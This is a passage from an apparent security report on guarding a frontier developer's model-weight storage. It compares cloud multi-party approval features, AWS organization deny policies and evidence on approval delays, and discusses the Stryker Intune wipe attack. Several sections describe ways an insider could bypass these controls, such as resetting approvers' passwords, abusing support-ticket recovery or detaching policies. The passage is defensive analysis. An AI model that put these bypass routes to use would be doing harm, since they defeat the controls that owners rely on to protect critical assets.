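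The recovery route also covers a more serious failure, in which someone deletes the customer's copy of IAM Identity Center, the AWS service that approvers use to log in. Approvers in every team that relies on it can then no longer vote, so no protected operation can go through. The approval feature doesn't cover this deletion, so one administrator with the right permission could probably do it. Under the recovery instructions, the customer appoints new approvers and leaves out all the previous ones. An attacker who caused the failure and then deceived AWS Support could therefore end up choosing the whole team. The approval requirement would then depend on how well AWS checks the support ticket.

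Snowflake's emergency route carries the same risk, because customers can also use it for a security incident that can't wait for normal review. An impostor could easily invent such an incident, and Snowflake doesn't specify what proof of identity its support staff ask for. Snowflake advises customers to give more than one person the top administrative role, so that fewer lockouts require the emergency route.

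Microsoft documents a deadlock that customers can create in Intune by turning on approvals in the wrong order. A group of approvers can approve requests only if an administrator has assigned the group to an Intune role, and that assignment is itself a role change. If an administrator turns on approval for role changes before assigning the group, the assignment needs approval from a group that can't yet approve anything.

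The documented workaround is to delete the access policy for role changes, wait three to five minutes, make the missing assignment and recreate the policy. Microsoft doesn't specify whether deleting the policy needs a second administrator's approval. If it doesn't, anyone allowed to delete access policies can use the workaround to avoid approval for role changes. If the same broken group has to approve the deletion, the workaround fails.

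If the approver group doesn't work, fixing the problem safely would need approval from a different group that already does. Intune makes this possible in principle, because customers choose a group of approvers for each access policy and can protect access policies as well as roles. Microsoft's simpler advice is to set up everything else first, check the role assignments, and turn on approval for role changes last.

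Workspace hardly needs an emergency procedure, because a super administrator can turn the approval feature off. This ability makes a lockout unlikely, but it also makes the protection weak.

| Feature | What needs approval | Who approves | Changing or removing the requirement | Expiry | Way out of a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | Access to isolated backup vaults; import of root payment certificates (May 2026) | A team of at least 3, with a threshold of at least 2 | Needs the team's approval | 24 hours; silence counts as rejection | Ticket to AWS Support |
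| Snowflake Multi-party Approval | 13 kinds of change to security settings | Named users; 2 approvals by default, which may include the requester's | Needs approval under a mandatory rule | 3 days by default, then 3 more to run the approved command | Ticket to Snowflake Support |
| Microsoft Intune | 8 kinds of resource, including roles and access policies | 1 other administrator from a chosen group | Creating an access policy needs approval; unclear for the deletion that ends the deadlock | 3 days | Delete the access policy for role changes |
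| Google Workspace | 15 settings | 1 other administrator with the right privileges | No second approval described | 3 days | A super administrator turns the feature off |
| Google Cloud lien protection | Temporary permission to remove liens | As many approvers as the customer requires | No second approval described | Permission ends after a set time, such as 1 hour | An administrator who controls roles grants the permission directly |

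### Impersonating an approver

Even a self-protecting rule fails if an attacker can pose as the people who enforce it. Suppose the frontier developer raises the threshold for its weights store to four of the five approvers. An identity administrator, who manages employees' accounts and logins, could reset four approvers' passwords, log in as each of them and vote. This would meet the threshold without changing any access rule, and every vote would appear to come from the right account.

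Let *i* be the number of people it takes to impersonate enough approvers. The smallest group that can get in is then

min(*a*, *r*, *m*, *e*, *i*)

If one identity administrator can reset everyone's password, *i* is 1 regardless of the approval threshold. Raising the threshold from one approval to four gives the administrator a little more work, but they still don't need an accomplice.

In February, AWS (2026) began requiring approvers to confirm each vote with a six-digit code sent to their registered email address. They have ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. AWS said it wanted to stop identity administrators from impersonating approvers by resetting their credentials or changing the system that checks their logins. In May, AWS (2026) announced that the codes also applied to votes on isolated backup vaults.

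The code is useful only if an attacker can't receive it. AWS takes the approver's email address from the same identity service that the administrator manages, so the administrator can change the address there. The new address probably can't receive codes until the approval team agrees, although AWS's technical documentation doesn't state this outright. *MfaMethod* includes a status that shows whether an approver's email-code setup still matches the identity service. According to *UpdateApprovalTeam*, making the two match again counts as a change to the team, which needs the team's approval.

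An attacker who can read the approver's existing mailbox doesn't need to change the address. If the same people manage a company's logins and email, one of them might be able to reset the password and then read the code.

Snowflake protects the approver's account more directly. Nobody can delete an approver named in an active policy. Resetting that person's password or changing their email address with a database command needs approval, as does turning off their multi-factor login. Accounts that programs use can't be approvers.

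The mandatory rule also covers changes to single sign-on, which lets a separate login service confirm users' identities to Snowflake. An attacker who could change which service Snowflake accepts might set up one that identifies the attacker as any approver. Requiring approval for that change blocks this attack within Snowflake. The rule doesn't control who administers the company's existing login service, so an administrator there may still be able to take over an approver's account.

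In Intune, the weak point is the group of approvers. Customers can require approval to change which groups hold a role, but Microsoft's list of protected resources doesn't mention adding a person to an existing group. If someone outside the approval process manages the approver group's membership, they may be able to add a person who will approve whatever they want.

Workspace's protected settings include several that an impostor would want to change, such as account recovery and single sign-on. But a super administrator who can turn off the whole feature can avoid the approval requirement without impersonating anyone.

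AWS addresses the cause of the problem by advising backup customers to keep the approval team in a second AWS organization, with its own login service, separate from the organization that holds the vaults. An identity administrator in the main organization then has no authority over the approvers' accounts. But if the same administrator runs both login services, *i* is still 1, unless the emailed codes stop them.

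## The case for fixed organization-wide limits

Approval features require a separate approval for each change, which is slow for a company that edits its access rules several times a day. Supporters of fixed limits argue that the company can instead use a guardrail policy to block the worst edits in advance and let local administrators make any other changes freely.

Software applies the limit the same way to every request, so a dishonest administrator can't look for a careless approver or wait until everyone is busy. The limit also applies to a thief using an administrator's account. Ordinary rule changes take no longer than before, whereas an extra approver would slow down every request. The limit takes effort only when someone writes it and when it blocks legitimate work.

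### How AWS passes limits down

AWS customers often divide their systems among several accounts, each with its own administrators. A company can join these accounts into an organization shaped like a tree. The root is at the top, organizational units (folders of accounts) are below it, and member accounts are inside the units. A separate management account controls the whole tree.

AWS's main guardrail is the service control policy, which a company can attach to the organization's root, an organizational unit or a single account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the policy limits what people and programs in the accounts it covers may do but doesn't grant them permissions, which must still come from the account's own access rules.

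AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains how the levels combine. An action needs an explicit "allow" at every level from the root down to the account, and a "deny" at any level overrides every "allow". For an account inside one unit, the actions open to a person are

(*G* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *A*₃) − (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ *D*₃)

where *G* is the set of actions that the account's own rules grant, *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets allowed at the root, the unit and the account, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are the sets denied there. A local administrator controls only *G*. Making *G* larger can't restore an action that is missing from one of the *A* sets or present in one of the *D* sets.

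By default, AWS attaches a policy at each level that allows everything, so a company can leave the *A* sets unchanged and write only denials. The results can still surprise people. In one of AWS's scenarios, the root denies access to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and a unit allows only S3, so the account in that unit can't use any service.

Classmethod's *I Tried Applying to an Existing Organization* (2026) describes a test by a Japanese cloud consultancy. The tester attached a policy to the root that stopped accounts from leaving the organization, then tried to leave from a member account. AWS blocked the attempt even though the tester's role had full administrator permissions.

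### A limit for the weights store

Suppose the frontier developer keeps its weights in an S3 bucket, a storage container, in one of its member accounts. The bucket's access rule is a document called a bucket policy. The company attaches this limit to the root:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:PutBucketPolicy", "s3:DeleteBucketPolicy"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-store",
  "Condition": {
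    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalARN":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/weights-rule-editor"
    }
  }
}
```

The "Action" line covers replacing and deleting the bucket policy, and the "Resource" line specifies the bucket. The condition exempts one role, "weights-rule-editor". A storage administrator with every permission in the account can no longer change this bucket's policy, but can still edit the policy of every other bucket.

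This is a narrower version of a ready-made limit that AWS leaves off by default, described in *Elective controls with preventive behavior*. AWS's version applies to all buckets and blocks people from replacing a bucket policy, but not from deleting it. If the bucket policy is what refuses access to everyone outside "weights-readers", deleting it would remove that restriction.

The company couldn't get the same protection by writing the denial into the bucket policy. Each AWS account has a root user, its original and most powerful login (unrelated to the root of the tree). AWS's *put-bucket-policy* explains that this user can replace or delete a bucket policy even if the policy explicitly forbids it. AWS allows this so that owners don't lock themselves out. Only a limit set outside the bucket, such as an organization's policy, can stop the root user.

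If the storage administrator can change who may use the exempt role, "weights-rule-editor", they can add themselves and then edit the bucket policy. To address this, AWS's *General examples* (2025) includes a second limit that stops everyone except a separate administrative role from changing a named role, including its permissions and the list of who may use it. The company should create the exempt role before attaching either limit, since an administrator might otherwise create it first.

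The storage administrator could also get to the weights without changing the bucket policy, by setting up automatic copying to another bucket or joining "weights-readers". The company needs a separate denial for each route, and a guardrail protects only against the routes its authors thought of.

### Outsiders, and Google Cloud's versions

Service control policies restrict the company's own people and programs. If the holder of the exempt role mistakenly opened the bucket to another company, a service control policy wouldn't stop that company's staff from reading it.

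AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes a companion tool that fills this gap. A resource control policy caps what anyone, including outsiders, can do to the organization's resources. The frontier developer could use one to refuse every request for the weights from outside the company, whatever the bucket policy allowed. This fits the second view better than the worked example, which takes editing away from local administrators. With a resource control policy, they can keep editing, but even their worst mistake won't expose the weights to outsiders. These policies work for only 25 of AWS's services, though these include S3 and the service that manages encryption keys. Neither kind of policy restricts certain built-in roles that AWS services use to act for the customer.

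Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes rules that the software checks before it looks at any grant, and that folders and projects inherit from the organization. In its example, Yuri and Tal both have a role that lets them edit other roles. The company denies role editing to everyone outside one central group, so Yuri, who is in the group, can still edit roles, but Tal can't.

A deny policy can use a wildcard to cover permissions that Google Cloud adds later, which keeps the limit up to date. The Kubernetes documentation warns that wildcards are risky in grants for the same reason, since they also cover later additions. However, deny policies can block only some permissions.

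Google Cloud's organization policies restrict how people may set up resources rather than who may act on them. One such policy bans the creation of service accounts, which are accounts for programs. For on/off policies like this, a project's setting can override its folder's, so a project can turn off a ban that its folder turned on. Changing an organization policy requires a particular administrator role. If a company gives this role to project administrators, the ban is a default they can override rather than a limit on them. In AWS, by contrast, nothing set at a lower level can undo a denial from above.

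### A guardrail with an exit

An intruder who can't exceed an organization's limits may try to remove the compromised account from the organization. AWS's *CIRT insights*, written by the team that helps AWS customers during security incidents, reports that attackers have started doing this. The inherited limits then stop applying, and the organization's central log stops recording what happens in the account. AWS recommends a service control policy that blocks accounts from leaving. It attaches one automatically to organizations created through its website after July 10, 2026, although customers can modify it.

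Companies sometimes have good reasons to let an account go, such as selling a division. AWS recommends transferring the account directly to the buyer's organization where possible, so that it is never without any organization's limits. For other cases, it suggests a "Transition" unit that doesn't have the denial. The process has four steps:

1. The team explains why a direct transfer won't work.
2. The security and IT administration teams review the request and approve it.
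3. Somebody in the management account moves the account into the Transition unit.
4. The account leaves the organization.

Every other account remains under the limit throughout. If the company instead lifted the limit from the root for an afternoon, an intruder in any account could do what the limit normally blocks.

The exit can remove more protection than the company intended, because moving an account to another unit also removes any limits that came from its old unit. If the company had attached its weights limit to the production unit, the limit would stop applying when the account moved to Transition. Attaching it to the root, as in the worked example, avoids this. A person with permission to move accounts could also skip the approval in step 2, because it is only a company procedure.

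### Who can remove the limit?

According to AWS's current documentation, service control policies don't apply to people or roles in the management account, and AWS advises customers to keep their resources in member accounts for that reason. Neither the worked example nor resource control policies would protect a weights store in the management account.

People in the management account may also be able to remove the limit from everyone else. AWS requires one permission to detach a policy, and the change takes effect immediately. Its instructions don't include a step for a second approver. Classmethod's tester ended the experiment by detaching the limit with one command.

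A top-level administrator could also rewrite the policy or, if the company hadn't attached it to the root, move the weights account to a unit the policy doesn't cover. Turning off service control policies detaches all of them across the organization. Turning them back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, so somebody has to reattach the others by hand.

If any top-level administrator can do these things alone, the smallest group that can get in is still one person, so *m* in the bypass argument is still 1. But the limit reduces the number of people who can get in alone. Suppose 12 local administrators and three top-level administrators could each edit the weights store's rule. After the company adds the limit and gives two people the exempt role, that number falls from 15 to five. An attacker then has fewer accounts to target, and the company has fewer people to vet.

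The question of whether to require stronger approval therefore still applies to changes in the organization-wide limits, but there are far fewer of these. Local administrators might make 1,000 rule changes a year while top-level administrators change the limits five times. The guardrail view is persuasive for the 1,000 local changes, but the five changes to the limits still need something like the stronger approval proposed in the first view.

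Companies can reduce the number of people who need the management account by managing limits from a dedicated member account, as a security benchmark in Tenable's *2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies* recommends. AWS lets a company give such an account permission to edit policies without permission to attach or detach them. This separation gives limited protection, because someone who can edit an attached policy can remove its restrictions without detaching it. But limits apply to member accounts, so the company could use another limit to stop the dedicated account from editing the one that protects the weights.

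The vendor could also control the limit. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a service, so far available to a limited number of customers, in which AWS manages the guardrails. One of them stops accounts from leaving the organization and protects certain roles. Nobody at the customer can change it, including a rogue administrator or the chief executive. However, AWS chose these limits to protect its own default setup, so they don't cover a customer's rule for a weights store, and the customer has to trust AWS's staff instead of its own.

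Limits can also contribute to lockouts. If nobody can use "weights-rule-editor", nobody can repair a faulty bucket policy in the ordinary way. AWS (2024) introduced a way to delete such a policy centrally, which helps with accidental lockouts but also gives the organization's top administrators another power over the store. The limit in the worked example probably blocks this repair too, because service control policies bind the root users of member accounts, so somebody would have to lift the limit first.

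### Using limits and approval together

Guardrails are most useful for actions that a company can name in advance and almost never wants. Approval is better when an action is sometimes right and a person has to judge the reason for it. Changing the access rule for the weights store partly fits both cases, because someone occasionally has to do it but almost nobody should.

The company can use the limit to allow only one role to make the edit, and require approval before anyone takes on that role. Schmidt (2025) suggests something similar for Google Cloud in *Just say no*, where people who need an exception to a deny policy can get it temporarily through Privileged Access Manager. With an approval step, editing the access rule for the weights would take two people, while administrators of other stores could work without waiting.

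The limit prevents a local administrator from editing the rule without approval, and the approval requirement prevents anyone holding the exempt role from acting alone.

The same combination is harder to apply to the limit itself, because AWS's own approval feature didn't cover service control policies as of May 2026. A company using AWS would have to require approval before anyone could take on a role with permission to detach the policy, and ensure that nobody held that permission permanently.

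### When exceptions pile up

AWS's *Service control policy examples* calls these policies "coarse-grained guardrails". A limit can depend on the action, the resource, the role and some other conditions, but the software can't determine whether a request has a good purpose. A limit that is too broad blocks legitimate work and leads people to ask for exceptions.

AWS's sample policy for keeping work in two European regions is a good example. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the sample exempts more than 40 services and individual actions because AWS runs some worldwide services from the United States. The exemptions include every action in the services that manage permissions and encryption keys, and AWS warns that the list may be out of date. Two named roles can bypass the limit entirely. In the service where AWS manages the guardrails itself, one regional exemption list has more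 than 100 entries.

A local team can't add its own exception to a service control policy, because a denial set at a higher level overrides any permission the team grants. A central administrator has to edit the policy, attach it more narrowly or move the team's account. If 40 teams each need six exceptions a year, the few central administrators receive 240 requests, and high-level changes become routine even though the limit was supposed to make them rare. Editing the policy can also affect every member account. For instance, removing the default "allow" from the root without replacing it blocks all member accounts from doing anything.

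The way an exception is written can also weaken a limit. AWS has published a sample policy that stops users from reading files outside the organization unless they have a particular tag. Adding the tag to a user gets around the limit without editing the policy, much as removing a file's label can, so a company with such a policy should treat adding the tag as a rule change.

More precise limits reduce the need for exceptions. AWS (2026) raised the number of service control policies a customer can attach at each point from five to ten, and doubled their maximum length to 10,240 characters. The change leaves room for finer distinctions, but longer policies are harder to check. AWS recommends testing a limit on a few accounts first and looking at which services people have used. Google Cloud offers a simulator that predicts what a new deny policy would block.

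Testing can find limits that disrupt current work, but not ones that will block future projects. Exceptions for new projects should therefore expire unless someone renews them. If people keep renewing the same exception, the company should probably change the limit.

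## The case for light approval and fast correction

Approval requirements and guardrail policies are both meant to stop a bad edit before it takes effect. Supporters of the third view would let most rule changes through quickly and focus on finding and undoing the bad ones.

Under light approval, an administrator who wants to edit a rule asks a teammate to review the edit and usually gets an answer the same morning. The software then applies the change, alerts everyone responsible for the system and keeps the old version, which any of them can restore with one command. The teammate's review replaces the weekly committee, the senior manager's signature and the list of approvers in other departments.

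Speed matters for security as well as convenience, because undoing a bad rule change is also a rule change. If every edit to the weights store's access rule needs three approvals, then an urgent edit to close a newly found hole needs them too. A company could let one person restore an earlier version without approval, but a dishonest administrator could use that shortcut to bring back a version that allowed more access. The shortcut is fairly safe only when the restored version allows less access than the current one, and even then it might cut people off in the middle of their work.

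### Evidence that slow approval does harm

Most of the numbers on delay come from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) sorted the teams of almost 1,000 respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how many changes caused a failure, and how long the team took to restore service. Elite teams released several times a day and got a change to users within a day. Low performers took one to six months, and about half of their changes caused a problem that needed fixing, compared with 15% or fewer in the other three groups.

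Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their organization required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. DORA also found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data supported the idea that extra approvals slow releases down, so people put more changes into each release, and the bigger releases fail more often.

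The same thing could easily happen with access rules. An administrator who can see the approval board only on Thursdays has a good reason to bring ten edits at once. The board then has to read ten edits and consider 45 pairs that might interact.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because slowness is part of the definition of a low performer. A company that waits a month for a board will have slow releases even if the board catches every mistake. The result on failures avoids this problem but has others. Respondents described their own organizations at one point in time, and DORA observes that companies often react to failures by adding approvals, so the failures may have come first. The link between change approvals and delivery performance was also significant only at the 5% level, while most links in the model were significant at the 0.1% level. Finding no evidence of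 a benefit is also weaker than finding that there is none, especially without an estimate of how large a benefit the survey could have missed.

The bigger limitation for access rules is that the statements in DORA's *Survey Questions* are about applications and production systems, for example whether an external body must approve production changes before anyone deploys them. Some respondents may have had access rules in mind, but the questions on change approval don't mention them. The survey defined a failed change as one that degraded a service, so an edit that quietly let the wrong person read a company's model weights would have counted as a success.

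DORA also compared kinds of approver rather than numbers of approvers. It still recommends that someone other than the author approve each change, preferably a teammate who reviews the code. It suggests adding automatic checks as well, to reject any change beyond a set limit, such as one that would raise computing or storage costs too much. For access rules, a company could have a teammate approve each edit while the software rejects any edit that opens a store to more than, say, 20 additional people. The survey is therefore an argument against approvers who are distant from the team, but it gives little reason to avoid a second or third approver who is close to the team.

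Some of the harm from approvals may come from confusion about the process, which is easier to fix. Respondents who knew the steps for getting a change approved, and were confident of getting through them in time, were 1.8 times as likely to be on elite teams. A page listing who approves what, and how long they usually take, might help a company more than removing an approval.

DORA's online guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. It warns against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then can't give enough attention to the ones that need real concentration, and it recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. It also advises making the regular process fast enough for emergencies. This advice is compatible with requiring stronger approval for a few rule changes, as long as the company doesn't require that approval for the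 rest.

### How people get around a slow process

Staff who can't get permission in time often find another way to do the job. Bartsch and Sasse's *How users bypass access control* (2013) studied 118 people's experiences at a multinational company and traced most of the problems to the procedures for changing permissions, such as long waits, and to inexperienced people making the decisions. Bartsch's *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (2012) gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same interviews.

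Of the 118 interviewees, 75 raised problems with permissions. Bartsch counted 58 mentions of people getting around the controls, of which 21 involved sharing passwords and 12 involved passing a document along by email or on a disc instead of arranging access to it. Interviewees generally described a high level of compliance and felt uneasy about breaking the rules, but one said that getting access could take months and that teams used somebody else's account in the meantime.

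Sharing a password can do more damage than granting the permission the borrower needed. The borrower can do everything the owner can, and the log records the borrower's actions under the owner's name. If the owner is one of the five people in "weights-approvers", the borrower can approve requests to open the weights store.

The company had two systems for sharing files, which makes for a useful comparison. To get into a shared folder, an employee filled in a form, and both a line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve it. To get into a site on Microsoft SharePoint, the employee clicked a link that emailed somebody chosen by the team, who decided alone. Bartsch tallied what interviewees said about each system, including the effects they described:

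| System | Mentions tied to procedures | Mentions tied to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared folders (central, formal) | 59 | 9 |
| SharePoint (local, informal) | 29 | 23 |

Moving the decision into the team seems to have reduced some delay but led to some bad decisions. One interviewee worried that an untrained user could open everything on SharePoint with a couple of clicks. Team decisions weren't always fast either. Requests could sit for months when the responsible person didn't answer, and unlike folder requests, they had no request number to use when following up.

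Bartsch warns that the counts aren't representative, since the sampling may have attracted people with complaints and the interviewees all worked for one company. More importantly, the "policy changes" in these interviews mostly gave one more person access to a folder or site, which this report calls ordinary access. The interviews are a good argument for granting access faster, and a company could do that while keeping strict approval for changes to the rules themselves.

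For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the burdens and benefits of complying, for themselves and for the organization. Companies should therefore manage compliance like a financial budget, since it can limit what their security measures achieve. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the study, adds that the burden accumulates across tasks and that perceived burden matters more than measured burden.

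If that is right, an extra approval on ordinary access may lead people to neglect some unrelated precaution, such as keeping their passwords to themselves. An extra approval on rule changes would do this much less, because most employees never edit an access rule. It would instead use up the patience of administrators, who have the best opportunities for workarounds. We can only guess whether they would react the same way. The slides mention passwords, encryption and patches as the security tasks the study examined, and 17 interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is.

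Researchers at University College London later called this habit "shadow security". The university's account of the research for REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, describes interviews with about 100 employees at each of two large organizations. Where the organization offered no workable way to be secure, employees devised their own compromises between security and getting work done.

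The best evidence about administrators themselves comes from *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), for which Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people in five organizations who managed access to files or buildings. Eleven had at least one colleague with similar powers, and the administrators' main worry was losing track of what the rules currently allowed. One of them, under the pseudonym David, trusted colleagues to handle normal requests but wanted to know about each change afterward, which is close to what supporters of light approval recommend.

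Four of the administrators tried to ban exceptions. David refused to add any to the software that controlled the doors. Instead, the security guards kept a list of who they could let into which room, and people got onto it by filling in a form at the guards' desk. This may have worked well, since it let guards spot unusual behavior, but the access rules in the software no longer described who could get in. A frontier developer that makes exceptions very hard to get could end up with a similar workaround, such as a colleague with permission to copy files doing it for everyone else.

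Bauer and colleagues recommend software that automatically notifies administrators of changes and prompts whoever makes a change to record why. They also suggest letting administrators preview and approve edits by less technical colleagues, so they aren't opposed to approval. Of the studies here, theirs comes closest to examining rule changes, but it included no for-profit companies or very large organizations and didn't test whether requiring approval prevented errors or caused workarounds.

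### The hours that approval takes

Suppose a company handles 400 requests for ordinary access and 10 rule changes a week. If an approver spends six minutes on an access request, adding one approver to each request takes

400 × 0.1 = 40 hours a week

which is a full-time job. A rule change needs closer reading, so allow 45 minutes. Adding one approver to each rule change takes

10 × 0.75 = 7.5 hours a week

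and adding two takes 15. Reviewing a rule change would have to take four hours before one extra approver cost as much as for ordinary access.

Approval also delays the people waiting for it, and together they usually lose more time than the approvers spend. An access request tends to hold up one person, whereas a rule change can hold up a team. If each person affected loses two hours of work, the 400 access requests use up 800 hours a week, and ten rule changes that each hold up eight people use up 160. There are 40 times fewer rule changes than access requests, but the time lost to them is only five times less, and 160 hours is the working week of four people.

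These figures are invented. A company can replace them with its own by recording how long changes wait for approval, as DORA suggests. If most of the wait comes from approvers being slow to open requests, the company can keep the threshold and either set a deadline for answering or choose less busy approvers.

### When approvers can't be reached

*Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends Microsoft Intune's approval feature but lists delay as a risk. It tells organizations to have at least two administrator accounts before they turn the feature on. With only two administrators, neither can make a change until the other is available to approve it.

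The effect of spare approvers is easy to calculate. If each approver is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least *M* out of *N* is

Σ C(*N*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *M* to *k* = *N*

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *N*. With *p* at 90%, a 2-of-2 rule needs both people, so it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A 2-of-3 rule succeeds if all three are reachable (0.729) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243), which comes to 97.2%. The last column below applies these chances to 10 rule changes a week, or 520 a year.

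| Approval threshold | Chance of reaching enough approvers | Rule changes a year that stall at first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | about 99 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | about 42 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | about 15 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | about 4 |

A 3-of-5 rule requires more approvals than a 2-of-2 rule but stalls far less often. A company can therefore strengthen approval and reduce delays if it appoints enough people who can judge the change. A small company may not have five such people.

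The calculation overstates how reliably large teams can approve changes, in two ways. First, it assumes that absences are independent. People tend to take the same week off in December, and a broken login service shuts out all the approvers at once. If events like these make the whole group unreachable 1% of the time, the 3-of-5 rule succeeds 98.2% of the time instead of 99.1%, so the number of stalled changes more than doubles. Adding approvers to the same group can't raise the success rate above 99%.

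How long the change can wait also matters. Somebody who is reachable 90% of the time within a working day may be reachable only half the time within an hour at night, when an engineer might need to shut out an intruder. At 50%, the 3-of-5 rule's success rate drops from 99.1% to 50%. The 2-of-3 rule also succeeds only half the time, and the 2-of-2 rule a quarter of the time.

Most stalled changes go through the next day. A true lockout happens when the approvers are permanently gone or when the approval process needs its own approval to start, as in the Intune deadlock. Spare approvers can't fix the second kind, so a company that requires stronger approval also needs emergency access, which it has to test in advance. Companies often skip such tests. In DORA's survey, only 40% of respondents ran at least one of three kinds of disaster-recovery test on live systems every year. Those tests covered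 hardware and application failures, not missing approvers, but a company that never practices switching to its backup data center probably doesn't practice its emergency access either. AWS's test approvals at least check that the ordinary approvers respond.

### What happens when people check afterward

A company that lets changes through and corrects the bad ones later needs someone to keep reviewing them. Bartsch tested a version of this approach at a medium-sized company, where some employees could switch on an "exception mode" in the business software and exceed their normal permissions without prior approval. The software logged what they did and assigned the review to a supervisor.

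Bartsch analyzed the log for 2010 and interviewed one supervisor and four of the 26 employees who could use the exception mode. Nine of the 26 used it. Its use was rare until the middle of the year, but in the second half it accounted for 19% of all the group's actions. One secretary used it for 48% of a year's actions. The secretary started using it regularly while covering for absent colleagues at another branch, and continued after they returned because the branch was busy and switching between accounts was a nuisance.

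The supervisor had meant to study the exceptions and act on them, but there were so many to acknowledge that the supervisor got used to them and stopped paying attention. Bartsch found no malicious use, and the exception mode let people finish urgent work when the responsible person was away. In one case the company also changed the software so that people no longer needed the exception. But the secretary's permissions, which were the actual problem, stayed as they were because the exception mode made them easy to work around.

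This was ordinary access at one company, with only five interviews, but it tested acting first and checking later fairly directly, and the checking lapsed within a year. Bauer and colleagues found a milder case in which two administrators, Beth and Sara, regularly received lists of who could open which doors but reviewed them only once or twice a year. When they did, they occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access. Approvers can also become careless, but neglected requests hold up people who will complain, and unread alerts don't.

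Rule changes may suit review after the fact better than exceptions did. Ten alerts a week is manageable, so a company could require someone to sign off on each change within a day and automatically undo any that nobody does.

Even prompt checking can't repair every kind of harm. In the inequality for an extra approver, *L* was the loss from one harmful change. Split it into two parts:

*L* = *F* + *h* × *t*

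where *F* is the harm done almost at once, *h* is the harm for each further hour, and *t* is the number of hours until somebody notices the change and undoes it. Fast correction reduces *t* and leaves *F* alone. If an administrator accidentally shuts a research team out of its own data, *F* is close to zero and *h* is the cost of idle researchers, so quick reversal deals with nearly all of it. It also prevents most of the harm that would build up over months, as when someone uses a model without safeguards.

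With model weights, *F* is nearly the whole loss, because reversing the rule change can't recover a copy. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. DORA's elite teams typically restored service in less than an hour, which is excellent for an outage but much too slow to stop that copy. That time is also measured from when the team detects the problem. Users report an outage within minutes, but they have little reason to report having too much access, so *t* for a bad rule change could be far longer.

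Combining Saltzer and Schroeder's one-day cooling-off delay with an alert would help, because anyone who receives the alert could stop a change before it takes effect. This gives the company some prevention without a quorum, and absent approvers can't cause a lockout. But the change goes through if nobody responds, whereas an AWS approval session treats no response as a rejection. An attacker could submit the edit at the start of a long holiday and count on nobody looking. For the weights store, the company would do better to require approval, so that the change is blocked if nobody responds. For a store of old marketing material, either a waiting period or an immediate change is probably safe enough.

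Light approval also depends on alerts and saved versions, and an administrator could switch off the alerts or delete the versions before making a harmful change. Even a company that uses light approval for most rule changes therefore needs stronger approval for changes to alerts and saved versions, as it does for logs.

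## Whether a second approver stops misuse and mistakes

In the inequality for an extra approver, *d* was the chance that the approver stops a harmful request. The case for stronger approval of rule changes depends on *d* being fairly high, which supporters of light approval doubt. *d* probably varies a lot with who sent the request. An approver who would block a thief using a stolen account might still miss a colleague's honest mistake or agree to help a dishonest friend.

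### Stolen accounts

On March 11, 2026, attackers disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping at Stryker, a large US maker of medical equipment. The attack reached only the company's internal Microsoft systems, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). The attackers, allegedly Iranian, used Microsoft Intune's built-in wipe feature to erase more than 200,000 devices, according to The Record's *Stryker says malware was involved in recent cyberattack as production lines reopen*. US prosecutors said the disruption interfered with emergency care in some Maryland hospitals.

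SOCRadar, a security company, pieced together the likely sequence from public reports:

1. The attackers took over an administrator's account.
2. They created a new global administrator, which is a top-level administrator in Microsoft's systems.
3. They used Intune to wipe devices in bulk.

SOCRadar cites a lower count of nearly 80,000 devices, all wiped between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, and warns that Stryker hasn't confirmed the full sequence. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber-response team, describes the same steps in *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, but both accounts may rest on the same early reporting. The first two steps are therefore less certain than the third.

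A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organizations to require approval from a second administrative account for device wipes and for changes to roles, scripts, applications and configurations. It also recommended phishing-resistant logins and giving each administrator only the permissions the job needs.

Approval wouldn't have stopped step 1, which calls for stronger logins. Intune's approval feature probably wouldn't have stopped step 2 either, because it covers roles inside Intune, and a global administrator's powers come from Entra, Microsoft's login service. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, recommends a separate Entra setting that requires approval before anyone activates an administrator role. That setting might have stopped the first account from creating the second.

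Requiring approval for wipes would have interrupted step 3. The wiping reportedly took place between 1 and 4 a.m. US Eastern time, when an honest approver would probably have been asleep, so the request would have waited until morning. That delay would have given Stryker some time to notice the intruders, though Intune wouldn't have alerted anyone to the request.

However, step 2 gave the attackers a second account. They could have requested the wipe from one account and approved it from the other if they could add the new account to the group of approvers, which a global administrator can usually do. Requiring approval only for wipes would then have added a few minutes' work to the attack.

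To stop the reported attack, a company would have to require approval for wiping devices, creating top-level administrators and changing the approver group's members. The last two are rule changes, so this attack is the strongest practical evidence for the first view.

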